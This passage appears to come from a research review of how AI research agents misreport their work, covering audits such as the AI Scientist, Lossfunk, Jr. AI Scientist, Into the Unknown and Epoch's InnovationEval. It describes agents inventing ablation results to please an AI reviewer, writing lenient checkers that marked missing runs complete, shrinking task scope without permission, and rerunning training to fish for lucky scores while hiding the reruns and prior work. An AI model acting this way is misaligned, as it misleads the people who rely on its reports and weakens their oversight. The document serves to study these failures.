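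Post-training could produce favourable reporting even if the scientific literature had no bias. In a common method, human raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the main model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. The raters usually have little time and may not know the subject. If they prefer a confident answer with a clear finding to a hedged one that reports no effect, the main model will learn to write the confident kind. Peters and Chin-Yee cite studies in which this kind of training made models more helpful but also more overconfident, or less inclined to hedge.

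Peters and Chin-Yee's results fit this explanation better than one based on training text alone. Summaries from three generations of Claude did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how much they overgeneralised, while several newer models from other developers overgeneralised more than older ones had. All these models were presumably trained on much of the same published science, so large differences between them suggest that something else in their training matters. But the training text also differs between developers, and Peters and Chin-Yee had no access to the training of any model they tested.

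All 26 models proposed fewer null hypotheses than humans did, and Bao and colleagues found no sign that models from the same company had more similar ideas. This suggests a shared cause, which could be shared training text, similar post-training at different companies, or the instruction to propose publishable ideas that every model received.

The two causes may also reinforce each other. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' study were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own, and their own hypotheses were seldom null. A developer who trained a model on such ratings could therefore pass on the habits of the published literature even after removing the bias from the training text. Experiments on agents can show whether a model spins results deliberately, imitates or fails to notice, but separating imitation learned from the text from imitation learned from the ratings would also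 require control over the model's training.

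## What outside experts found in individual AI-written papers

Anyone who compares an agent's paper with its code and result files can see where they disagree. Few people have made this comparison closely, and each has covered only a handful of papers. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran Sakana's first AI Scientist and compared its papers with the runs. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, described four attempts with a pipeline they built at the research group Lossfunk. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, checked papers from their own system at the University of Tokyo. Developers know where to look for faults in their own systems and have little reason to invent any, but they also choose which faults to publish.

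These systems ran on language models from 2024 and 2025, which much stronger models have since replaced. The findings are therefore historical, but they still show how misreporting happens. The table compares four runs with what the agents wrote about them.

| Experiment | What the run produced | What the agent wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper cross-validation (Beel and colleagues) | One setting tested instead of the planned four, and no new run of the standard method | A paper in which the cheaper method looked better than the standard one |
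| Energy-saving film recommender (Beel and colleagues) | Training time of 115 seconds instead of 116, with higher memory use | A paper claiming a successful energy-efficient algorithm |
| New way of training a world model (Trehan and Chopra) | Zeros in place of rewards, and a baseline 95% below its established score | "Hypothesis successfully validated!" |
| Extra ablation studies (Miyai and colleagues) | No such experiments | Ablation results, added after a reviewer asked for them |

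### Twelve experiments with the first AI Scientist

Beel and colleagues gave the AI Scientist, running on GPT-4o, a small program that recommends films, a public dataset of film ratings and the goal of saving energy. They supplied two ideas and the system added ten. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and the agent often cycled through the same flawed versions of a program without fixing it. The other seven became papers, at about $6 each. Four of the seven contained wrong or hallucinated numbers, for both settings and performance scores.

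The five crashes are failed runs, so omitting them from the papers hid no evidence about the ideas. The wrong numbers matter more, but Beel and colleagues do not sort them by type. Some may be fabricated and others misattributed.

The cross-validation paper's conclusion would be wrong even if every number were genuine. Cross-validation estimates how well a model performs by training and testing it on several different splits of the data. The agent was supposed to study a version that saves energy by using fewer splits. This cannot make the model better, so the agent should have recognized the apparent improvement as a sign of a mistake. Instead, it wrote the code once and left it unchanged through the four remaining rounds.

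The energy-saving paper is a case of spin. The one-second saving is less than 1% of the training time, and the agent did not test whether it was larger than the ordinary variation between runs. The paper also did not discuss what the method's extra memory use meant for its goal of saving energy.

The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, but it missed the flawed results and objected mostly to other things, such as the use of a single small dataset. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted, so its rejections are weak evidence that a paper is poor.

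One documented case proves that a fault occurs, and the files can show how it arose, but estimating how often it occurs takes many more papers. If the seven papers were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share with wrong numbers would run from about 18% to 90%. Even this range is too narrow for the AI Scientist in general, because all seven papers share one dataset, one starting program and one language model. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still cites both figures as evidence that autonomous research can produce poor papers. The figures support that claim, but they are not a failure rate for current systems.

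Papoyan, a student on a machine learning course at Beel's university, ran a separate replication, *AI Scientist in Practice*, using the same system, language model and dataset. Three of the eight experiments failed. The two studies share nearly the whole set-up, so adding these experiments to the earlier twelve would make the evidence look broader than it is.

Papoyan checked whether the numbers in each abstract matched the tables in the same paper, but gives no count of invented results. All five papers reported some benefit in time, energy or accuracy, but none had error bars or repeated any experiment with different random seeds, so a reader cannot tell whether these gains were due to chance. Several papers had only file names where the plots should have been. One paper did report that one of the two techniques it tested had not worked well.

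### Lossfunk's four attempts

Trehan and Chopra used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose ideas, plan experiments and judge results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the programs and the papers. Three of the four ideas failed during implementation or evaluation.

One of these produced the "validated" hypothesis in the table. The plan was to find a better way to train a world model, the part of a system that predicts how its surroundings will change. Claude Code rewrote the baseline from scratch and mistakenly passed it zeros in place of the rewards for balancing a pole on a cart. Another line of code stopped the new training signal from reaching the model. The agent announced that the new method matched the baseline, which may have been literally true, since neither could learn the task properly. But the run had failed, so its result had no bearing on the hypothesis.

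Trehan and Chopra trace such claims to evaluations that relied on the coding agent's own summaries instead of the raw logs. In this case, the pipeline's evaluating model did find the problem. It rated the implementation's fidelity as low and classed the experiment as an invalid test, and the experiment did not lead to a paper. The false claim is therefore evidence of what an agent may write in an internal report, but not of what would have appeared in a finished paper.

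In another attempt, training was so slow that the program completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour. Claude Code replaced the planned search method with a simpler one but kept the original name, which the evaluating model called a misnomer. The test was also too easy, since both the new method and the baseline avoided almost every accident in a small grid world. The agent ran the experiment with only one seed. The result was inconclusive, but in a paper it could easily have passed for evidence that the two methods perform equally well.

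The remaining failure was an attempt to teach game-playing agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The research agent openly acknowledged its shortcuts in the code. In a note in one version, it described the program as a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton implementation", meaning a bare minimum version. In another, it warned that the program was not expected to reach impressive scores. Someone who read only a paper based on this code would not have seen either warning.

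The fourth idea led to a published negative result. The agents proposed that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, would make the model's answers inconsistent, and that measuring this inconsistency could detect them. The detector worked badly, and the pipeline changed the project into a study of why. The final abstract states the original hypothesis and reports that the method missed 85% to 98% of harmful prompts. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper after a check of its code. The conference accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

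The first draft was less frank, stressing the positive aspects and playing down substantial limitations. People had to point out degenerate outputs and results that were not statistically significant. Trehan and Chopra then edited the paper with Claude Code in two rounds, the second to tone down overoptimistic claims. On the conference's checklist, they rated the writing as at least 95% AI-generated, with people limited to a final check and minor copy-editing. Both accounts could be accurate, since changing a few sentences can decide whether a paper reports its results honestly. But the published version is weak evidence of what the agents would have reported without help.

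Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that four ideas are too few to estimate how common each fault is. People also stopped most of the failing experiments, so nobody knows how many the agents would have written up as successes.

### What developers disclosed about their own systems

The Jr. AI Scientist starts from a published paper and its code and tries to improve on the method. Miyai and colleagues had it write 18 papers, six for each of three starting papers. An expert chose the best paper from each set of six, and the researchers then checked those three against the code and results.

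None of the three papers cited a nonexistent source or used a method that leaked test data. But at least two described additional experiments that the system had never run, although the developers had told the writing agent not to include any. These experiments appeared in ablations and further analyses rather than the main results, so even a careful reviewer could miss them. At least two papers also reported findings that were not visible in their figures.

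These were the best papers, so the others may have been worse. An AI reviewer gave one of the chosen papers a score of 6 out of 10 and gave two unchosen papers on the same topic 6.25 and 6.5. The developers found more hallucinated numbers and claims in the two higher-scoring papers. In this comparison of three papers, a better score did not mean more accurate reporting.

Miyai and colleagues also describe how some fabrications arose during development. After drafting a paper, the system collected comments from an AI reviewer and revised the text. When the reviewer complained of too few ablation studies, the writing agent often made some up, and the review score rose. The reviewer had no access to the result files and could not tell real studies from invented ones.

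To reduce fabrication, the developers told the agent not to invent data and gave it a structured summary of every experiment, with its settings and outcome. The summary was particularly important because the agent still tended to fabricate when it had too little information about the real experiments. Even with both measures, the papers they later checked contained invented experiments. This suggests that the agent sometimes fabricates when a reviewer asks for something and it has nothing real to supply. Miyai and colleagues do not report how often the agent fabricated before and after each change.

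The system's instructions may also have encouraged spin. One file contained instructions for the writing agent to report results accurately "even if they are negative or inconclusive", but to leave out any section on limitations. The prompt for generating feedback included instructions to look for exaggerated claims and cherry-picked seeds, but also to suggest how to make claims more compelling "instead of flagging claims as overstated". Miyai and colleagues attribute the overinterpreted figures to the difficulty of interpreting results. The agent may also have been following these instructions, and rerunning the system without them would help separate the two explanations.

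Some of the system's false gains came from the code. One task was to tell images of familiar classes from images of unfamiliar ones. By convention, the test program loads the two groups separately, so each batch contains images from only one group. The agent repeatedly wrote code that normalised its calculations within each batch, which made an image's score depend on the group it was loaded with. This raised accuracy without making the method better at recognising unfamiliar images. A paper based on this code could report every number exactly as it appears in the result files, so finding the fault takes someone who knows the field and reads the code.

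Sakana's disclosures are more general. In their *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues list common failures of the AI Scientist, including wrong implementations of the main idea, a lack of methodological rigour, errors in running experiments, and hallucinations such as inaccurate citations, but the list does not include how often each occurs. The three papers they sent to a workshop are a poor guide to these rates, because the team chose them partly for having code that ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. Yamada and colleagues still found "several noteworthy limitations" when they inspected the experiments and code behind these papers. The team judged one of the three good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

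Some developers now plan for this kind of inspection from the start. *FARS* (2026), which presents a newer automated research system, combines reviews by human experts with a check of each paper against its source files because, its developers say, current automated reviewers are not designed to detect unverifiable results or methods that differ from the code. Newer agents still produce papers with these problems. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), 77% of Kimi Code's papers did not match its own files, the highest rate of any agent tested, and some reported baselines that it had never run.

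## Large audits that compare papers with run records

Larger audits grade many papers by the same rules to estimate how common misreporting is. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues published one with their benchmark *Into the Unknown*, for which nine agents wrote 135 papers. Of these, 114 (84%) failed a research integrity check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues then re-analysed the verdicts and found that most of the failures were mismatches between the paper and the work the agent had done, with little sign of outright cheating.

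### How the benchmark grades a paper

Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups, so there was no known answer to grade against. Each scientist instead set conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Some follow-ups require a method that beats an existing one. About half are exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate.

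The agents received the rules in advance. Every number in a paper had to trace to a log entry. In one plasma problem, the agent had to commit to a list of settings before running its experiments, report all of them, and log anything it abandoned. Under the instructions, reporting only the favourable settings counted as selective.

Claude Opus 5 drafted two lists of questions from the scientists' conditions, and the scientists corrected them. One list covers the science and the required files. The other covers integrity, for example whether the code uses the method the paper describes. The LLM judge, GPT-6-Astra, answered every question four times. A paper meets a criterion if at least three of the four answers are favourable, and it passes the integrity check only if it meets every criterion. On average, about 18 integrity criteria counted for each paper.

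| Agent | Papers meeting every integrity criterion (of 15) | Papers meeting at least 90% of them | Share of criteria met | Papers with a mismatch between paper and code | Median hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% | 0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% | 5 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% | 5 | 5.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% | 15 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% | 15 | 4.8 |
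| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.6% | 13 | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% | 12 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% | 14 | 5.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 | 13.9 |

The all-or-nothing rule turns moderate differences in accuracy into large differences in pass rates. If an agent had an independent 97.8% chance of meeting each of 18 criteria, 67% of its papers would pass, close to GPT-6-Astra's actual 11 of 15. With a 66.5% chance, fewer than one in a thousand would. A score of zero out of 15 therefore does not mean that an agent misreported most of its work. The rule also ignores severity, so a wrong number of training rounds fails a paper just as an invented baseline does.

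How many of an agent's papers pass also depends on how its errors are spread across them. GPT-5.6-Sol met slightly fewer criteria than Claude Opus 5.5, but more of its papers passed because its errors were concentrated in fewer papers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the runs behind papers that passed took a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 9.2 hours for papers that failed. The strongest agents finished sooner, and the difference disappears once the researchers control for the agent and the problem, so long runs do not seem to cause misreporting.

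### What the failing papers got wrong

Lee and colleagues sorted the failures into seven overlapping categories. The text did not match the code in 90 papers, reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and 68 papers claimed work the agent had not completed. Held-out data was used during development in 23 papers, 21 drew misleading comparisons or conclusions, and 15 misreported baseline results. Two presented values written directly into the code as if the agent had computed them.

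Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted failed criteria instead of failed papers. Of 2,376 integrity criteria, 469 (20%) failed, and the failure rate varied greatly depending on what a criterion tested.

| What the criterion tests | Share of criteria failed |
|---|---|
| Whether the paper matches the code | 52% |
| Whether numbers trace to the records | 38% |
| Whether the paper discloses what it held fixed | 32% |
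| Whether the agent followed its stated method | 27% |
| Whether claims about completed work are true | 26% |
| Whether baselines are reported honestly | 8% |
| Whether reporting is selective | 5% |
| Whether results are written into the code | 1% |

Typical failures were small discrepancies between the paper and what the agent had done. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs recorded 320. Another reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. A third described an "identical schedule" for conditions whose schedules differed, and a fourth described a term that the final simulation never applied.

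### Numbers from the wrong experiment

The judge's verdicts do not distinguish invented numbers from misattributed ones. To find out which were more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand, comparing each with the agent's result files. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 were supported, 47 appeared in the files only as some other result, and six could not be found. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers in these papers are misattributed.

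One paper misattributed a fidelity of 0.9992 to its proposed method, when the files recorded that value for the baseline. Others reported a standard deviation as a mean, or one seed's result as the average of three. Of the six missing numbers, some came from earlier publications and others seem to come from calculations that the agent never saved.

But a number can also appear in the files by coincidence. To test this, the researchers changed the last digits of reported numbers so that they were certainly wrong, and 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the agent's files. An invented number would therefore often have matched too, and under the labelling rules it would have counted as misattributed. One paper reported that its method needed 1.57 times as many operations of a certain type, and the only matching entry was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. The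 match doesn't show whether the agent copied the wrong line or made the number up.

The researchers found such unrelated matches in only a few cases, and a baseline's score reported for the proposed method is much better evidence of a mix-up. Four in five is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of unsupported numbers that occur somewhere in the files, but an upper estimate of the share that the agent took from the wrong place. To correct for coincidence, researchers could mix altered numbers in with the real ones, have annotators label them all without knowing which were altered, and count how many of the altered numbers seemed to have a plausible wrong source.

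The labels also do not record whether the wrong number was better or worse than the right one. Honest copying errors should make a method look better about as often as they make it look worse. If most of the wrong numbers favored the proposed method, carelessness alone would not explain them. An agent might, for example, recheck disappointing numbers and accept favorable ones. The researchers released their labels, so others could test this.

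### How agents came to make false claims

The transcripts show how some of the errors arose. Lee and colleagues chose three behaviours in advance and had Claude Opus 5 look for them in 64 runs. Three of the researchers then checked all 192 labels, agreed on 156 and settled the rest by discussion. The sample contains no runs by GPT-6-Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, two of the three agents that did best on integrity.

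The most common behaviour was lenient self-checking, which appeared in 58 of the 64 runs: six of GPT-5.6-Sol's 12 runs and all 52 runs by other agents. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two sizes, but its launch program included only one of the sizes. The agent then wrote a checker that took its list of expected runs from the launch program instead of the plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs were missing. The agent kept relying on this checker in later reviews.

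Claude Opus 4.8 declared one of its papers verified after checking only for formatting errors and leftover placeholders and finding none. It later found that a table listed just 17 of the 27 features the paper claimed to use. In another run, a test program printed "FAIL" because an error slightly exceeded its limit. The same model attributed the error to rounding in the output file and called the formula validated.

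In 21 runs, the agent reduced the scope of the work without permission. One task required GLM-5.3 to train on colour images with 64 filters. It estimated that six runs would take 30 hours, so it used 16 filters and fewer, smaller images, although nobody had set a time limit. It then treated good results at the smaller scale as meeting the requirement. Kimi K3 reduced the scope in all five of its runs in the sample, GPT-5.6-Sol in one of 12, and Claude Fable 5 in one of 14.

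Reducing the scope of a study is not misreporting if the paper discloses it. Claude Opus 4.8 skipped some compute-heavy simulations because it had an argument that their results would equal those of runs it had already done, and it recorded the substitution in its log of attempts. But its final checker covered only the other half of the required simulations and marked the whole set as passed. Someone who read only the checker's output would have believed that the agent had run everything.

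The third behaviour, which the researchers call insufficient backtracking, appeared in 34 runs. The agent noticed that it had missed a requirement, then documented the failure or accepted a weaker result instead of trying further. This is a fault in a test of whether agents can complete a project, but it can be good reporting. GPT-5.6-Sol tried at length to improve a method, acknowledged that the method still missed its target for sample efficiency and did worse on three further materials, and centred the paper on those results. An agent that kept trying until it met the target could have produced a result selected from its attempts.

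Some agents changed the claim after missing the target. Claude Opus 4.8 was supposed to show that a new component makes the resources needed by a quantum algorithm grow more slowly. Its data showed only a constant saving, and it wrote that it "must reframe the paper" around that. The new claim was weaker but fitted the data better. Whether such a paper is honest depends on whether it discloses the original target.

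### Whether "not honest" is the right name

Lee and colleagues describe the 114 failing papers as "not honest", but that label is hard to apply to the paper that reported ten seeds when the agent had run only nine. If the tenth run crashed and the agent forgot to correct the text, the claim is false but nearly harmless, because the average is still unbiased and its standard error is about 5% larger than it would be with ten runs.

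If the agent completed all ten runs and dropped the worst, the same sentence hides the selection. For normally distributed scores, dropping the lowest of ten raises the average by 0.17 times the standard deviation of a single run. That is about half the standard error of a nine-run average, and it always favours the method.

Some false claims do not affect the result. One task required ten runs of each of five methods. Claude Opus 4.8 ran one method only once, because that method was deterministic, but then said the logs were complete for ten seeds of all five methods.

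A dishonest claim is ordinarily one that its author believes is false, and the integrity check does not test for belief. Claude Fable 5's checker confirmed its mistaken count, so the model probably had no reason to doubt that count. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compare the errors to the common and mostly inadvertent mistakes in published psychology papers. They recommend better record-keeping, such as having agents insert numbers directly from result files instead of retyping them.

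There is a case for the harsher name. The agents knew the rules, had no deadline and could review their work over several sessions. A careless false claim also misleads readers as much as a deliberate one. Both numerical examples above overstate the work, since the agents reported 400 rounds after running 320, and ten seeds after running nine. Random errors would sometimes understate it. But the researchers chose these examples as illustrations, and nobody has counted how many of all such errors go in each direction.

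The phrase "inaccurate account of the work" would describe what the judge measured without implying a motive, and would leave "dishonest" for cases where a transcript shows that the agent made a claim it knew was false.

### Why the judge may miss omitted runs

The 5% figure for selective reporting, the fault that most directly hides null results, may be too low because this is the hardest fault on the list for the judge to detect. The judge can find a mismatch between paper and code by comparing the two, but it can find an omitted run only if there is some trace of that run outside the paper.

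Agents often leave no such trace. In one of the transcripts, GLM-5.3 noticed that its program had written every seed's calibration results to the same file, so only the last seed's survived. Another agent kept the results of pilot runs in a temporary folder outside its working directory, where a judge reading the submission would not find them. The judge found the required files or records inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions. These could include a plan dated before the experiments, training logs for each seed or a list of attempted work.

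If the judge detected one in four cases of selective reporting, a recorded rate of 5% would correspond to a true rate of 20%. Nobody has measured the judge's detection rate, but researchers could do so by deleting unfavourable runs from complete submissions, adjusting the papers to match and having the judge grade the altered submissions.

The true rate may nevertheless be low in this benchmark, because the instructions prohibited selective reporting. One agent found that its method was the best of five with many measurements but the worst with few. It reported both results, writing that reporting only the favourable one would be "exactly the selective reporting the contract forbids". Many of the problems also had no single score to maximise, so agents had one less reason to report selectively. The 5% figure is therefore a poor guide to the behaviour of agents that have to improve a score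 and have received no such warning.

### What a second judge changed

GPT-6-Astra graded its own papers and those of its competitors, and it placed itself first. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 submissions under the same criteria. Claude passed 12 of them, while the original judge had passed six. The two judges agreed on 22 submissions. Of the other eight, Claude passed seven and the original judge passed one.

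Most of this change came from small differences on individual criteria. On average, the share of criteria that a paper failed was 5.4 percentage points lower with the second judge, which was enough to double the number of passes under the all-or-nothing rule.

| Developer of the agents | Papers | Criteria failed by GPT-6-Astra | Criteria failed by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
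| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

The second judge was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, as one would expect if it favoured its own developer's models. But the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the judges used different software with different access to files. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, so GPT-6-Astra's preference for its own developer's models probably does not fully explain their lead.

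Chance may explain part of the disagreement, because the second judge graded 26 of the 30 papers only once. It almost always gave the same answers on the four papers it graded repeatedly, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues concluded that the judges really differed. A larger test by Lee and colleagues suggests more caution. They had each model grade 52 submissions four times. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same overall integrity verdict every time for 69% of the submissions, compared with 87% for GPT-6-Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent on single criteria, but the few grades it changed more often decided whether a paper passed.

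If the second judge had judged all 135 papers as it judged these 30, about 50 would have passed and 85 would have failed. This projection is rough because the sample is small, but it suggests that a more lenient judge would still find widespread inaccuracy, though in fewer than 114 papers.

Neither study shows which judge is right about integrity. Lee and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of scientists, who each read three papers without knowing which agents had written them. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' assessments of whether a paper had met its goal, and with 83% of the major weaknesses they raised that its questions covered. But nobody asked the scientists to compare the papers' numbers with the logs, so this test supports the scientific grades more than the integrity grades. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not have people decide which judge was right on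 the criteria where the two disagreed.

A judge may also check too few numbers. The rubric averaged about 2.4 criteria per paper on whether numbers trace to the records, while the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues could process automatically contained about 147 decimal or percentage figures each. A paper with correct headline numbers can therefore do well on these criteria even if other numbers are wrong.

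### Two other audits and why the rates differ

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (published in May 2026) used a set-up called ResearchArena, in which three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in all. Two of the study's human researchers jointly inspected every paper, its files and the reviews it had received from language models. They looked for numbers that differed from the result files and for settings or components that differed from the code.

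They found such mismatches in 2 of 39 papers by Codex with GPT-5.4 (5%), 12 of 39 by Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 (31%) and 30 of 39 by Kimi Code with Kimi K2.5 (77%), or 38% of all papers. The rates of invented or incorrect references followed the same order, at 8%, 36% and 72%.

The accuracy of Codex's papers came partly from modest claims. Codex planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 13.2 for Kimi Code, and often described its work as a pilot study. The researchers judged 41% of its papers underpowered, for example because they used one small dataset or a single seed. A null result in such a paper may be inconclusive, but describing the work as a pilot warns readers of this. Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time on them, and 82% of its papers were underpowered. A third of them also left out planned components.

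A reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code the highest average score, 5.45 out of 10, and Codex 4.93. Language models that could also inspect the files lowered Claude Code's average by 0.85 and Codex's by 0.42, which nearly closed the gap. Access to the files reduced the advantage of papers that looked better than the work behind them.

A widely cited higher figure comes from MLR-Bench (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which has 201 open-ended tasks from machine learning workshops and uses language models to review the resulting papers. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. The figure counts fabrication together with invalid experiments, which can result from a bug even if the agent reports the output accurately.

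| Audit | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Papers that failed at least one integrity criterion | 84% |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues, same papers | All integrity criteria that failed | 20% |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues, same papers | Criteria on selective reporting that failed | 5% |
| *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* | Papers with numbers or settings that differ from the files | 5% to 77%, by agent |
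| MLR-Bench | Inspected cases with fabricated or invalid results | About 80% |

The first three rows describe the same 135 papers, so a single set of papers can yield rates from 5% to 84% depending on what is counted. The 84% from *Into the Unknown* and the 80% from MLR-Bench measure different things, since the first includes papers with one wrong setting and the second covers only experimental results. The audits also use the word "fabricated" differently. ResearchArena's researchers use it for any mismatch between a paper's numbers or settings and its files, including many that Alfaqeeh and colleagues would call misattributed.

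For the same reasons, the rates cannot show a trend over time. Codex with GPT-5.4 had mismatches in 5% of its papers in ResearchArena, while nine of the 15 papers by its successor GPT-5.6-Sol failed in *Into the Unknown*. This does not show that the newer model was less accurate, because it worked on open problems in the physical sciences and had to meet about 18 criteria to pass. A fair comparison would give both models the same problems and instructions, and have the same people or judge check the results.

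Comparisons between agents within one audit are more reliable, because all the agents face the same rules. In both recent audits, papers by agents running on OpenAI's models matched their run records most closely. ResearchArena's figures came from human inspection, which suggests that this lead is not due only to an LLM judge's bias toward its own developer's models. But each developer's models ran in that developer's own software, so the lead could come from the software as well as the models.

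## Agents that reran experiments until the score improved

Transcripts can show that an agent selected among repeated runs, and sometimes why, even when an audit of its papers and files would miss it. In a test called InnovationEval, the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that two leading models repeated nearly identical training runs, although their transcripts show they knew this would falsely inflate their scores. One model mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and the other left them out.

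### The task and the human method

Each agent had to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. It had to think of ideas, write the code, run and analyse the experiments, and continue until it succeeded or gave up. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours (hours on one of the processors used to train models) and had no internet access.

Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that neither model had seen. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues introduced SDPO in January 2026, in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, to fix a weakness in a common method called GRPO. Under GRPO, a model makes several attempts at a question, and each attempt earns a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less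 likely. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets the same credit or blame, even if only one token was wrong. If all the attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

SDPO uses the model as its own teacher. The model first answers the question. It then receives feedback, such as an error message or a successful attempt at the same question, and works out how probable each token of its original answer is in light of that feedback. The credit for a token y is

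log [ π(y | x, f, earlier tokens) / π(y | x, earlier tokens) ],

where π is the probability the model assigns, x is the question and f is the feedback. A token gets a negative value if the feedback makes it less probable. In one example, the model had written a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Most tokens kept values near zero, and the negative values picked out the mistake.

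On science questions and tool use, Hübotter and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% with an improved version of GRPO. On competitive programming problems, the figures were 48.8% and 41.2%.

Epoch reported each agent's result as a share of SDPO's gain, which is in effect

(agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score).

An agent that only matched the baseline would get 0%, and one that matched SDPO would get 100%.

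### From 35% of the human gain to 15%

GPT-5.6 Sol's method improved slightly on the baseline. Judged generously, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye therefore compared scores after similar amounts of elapsed time. They also excluded gains they considered outside the scope of the task, such as those from reruns. Together, these corrections lowered the figure to 15%, so the drop of 20 percentage points does not measure the effect of the reruns alone.

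The correction for time is reasonable, since a method that trains longer can score higher without being better. Hübotter and colleagues had also compared methods by elapsed time, giving each method one hour and then five hours. The remaining 15% was not clearly an innovation, because Sol seems to have copied earlier methods it had access to.

Fable 5's technique did not usefully improve performance, and Epoch credited it with 2% of SDPO's gain. SDPO gained 3.6 points on science questions and tool use, so 2% of that would be less than a tenth of a point, and Sol's 15% would be about half a point. SDPO's gain on Epoch's tasks may have been larger or smaller, but a difference of a tenth of a point would be very hard to tell from chance.

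### What the agents wrote about their reruns

An agent can repeat a training run to measure noise or to collect lucky scores, and the logs could look the same in both cases. Fable 5's purpose was clear from its transcript, where it described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Each run saves several checkpoints, which are copies of the model made during training. Their scores vary by chance, so another run gives the agent more scores to choose from.

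The agents had enough compute for many reruns. Each run in the SDPO paper took about six hours on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours, so 3,000 GPU-hours would be enough for about 125 runs of that size. If SDPO's gain is 3.6 points and scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of one point (an invented figure), the best of five runs of a useless method would beat its true score by 1.16 points on average. That would look like 32% of SDPO's gain, and the five runs would use 4% of the compute budget.

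Fable 5 claimed an improvement that came from this kind of noise. It mentioned the reruns in its write-up only in passing, and only for some of the metrics. Sol did not mention its reruns at all. This is selective reporting, because the agents chose which runs to present by their scores. It also hid a null result. Reporting that Fable 5's technique did not beat the baseline would have helped anyone considering the same idea.

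Hübotter and colleagues also reported the highest score that each method reached within the time limit, but they said so in the caption of their table and did the same for GRPO. They wrote that SDPO won "across almost all runs", which slightly overstates the result, since it lost four of its 20 comparisons with the main version of GRPO. Readers can see this because the table includes the unfavourable scores. Sol's write-up gave readers no similar way to discover the reruns.

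### Old methods presented as new

Both agents also exaggerated how new their methods were. They described the mechanisms in detail even though these did little, and barely acknowledged earlier work even where their own reasoning showed that they had built on it. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", but that they left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. Checking the numbers against the result files would not catch this kind of spin and omission.

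Epoch then gave the task to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Both showed signs of having memorised its details. Their results are therefore weak evidence of whether either model can invent a method, but they show how the models treated a source they knew.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model with a method it derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Owen and Bye attribute most of that score to memorisation. The model knew the name SDPO, since it had searched the starting code for it. But in its write-up it did not mention SDPO or say that it had started from an existing method, so someone who read only the write-up would have credited the model with inventing the method.

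Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented another change as its main novelty, although that change contributed little to the score. The negative experiments are weak evidence against SDPO, because the model may have implemented it wrongly. Reporting them could still have helped others find any mistake.

In a separate test, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, and the model still did not match the original score. A lack of ideas therefore does not fully explain the poor results. An agent that knows a good method but can't make it work faces the same choice between reporting the failure and presenting something else as a success.

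### How far the evidence goes

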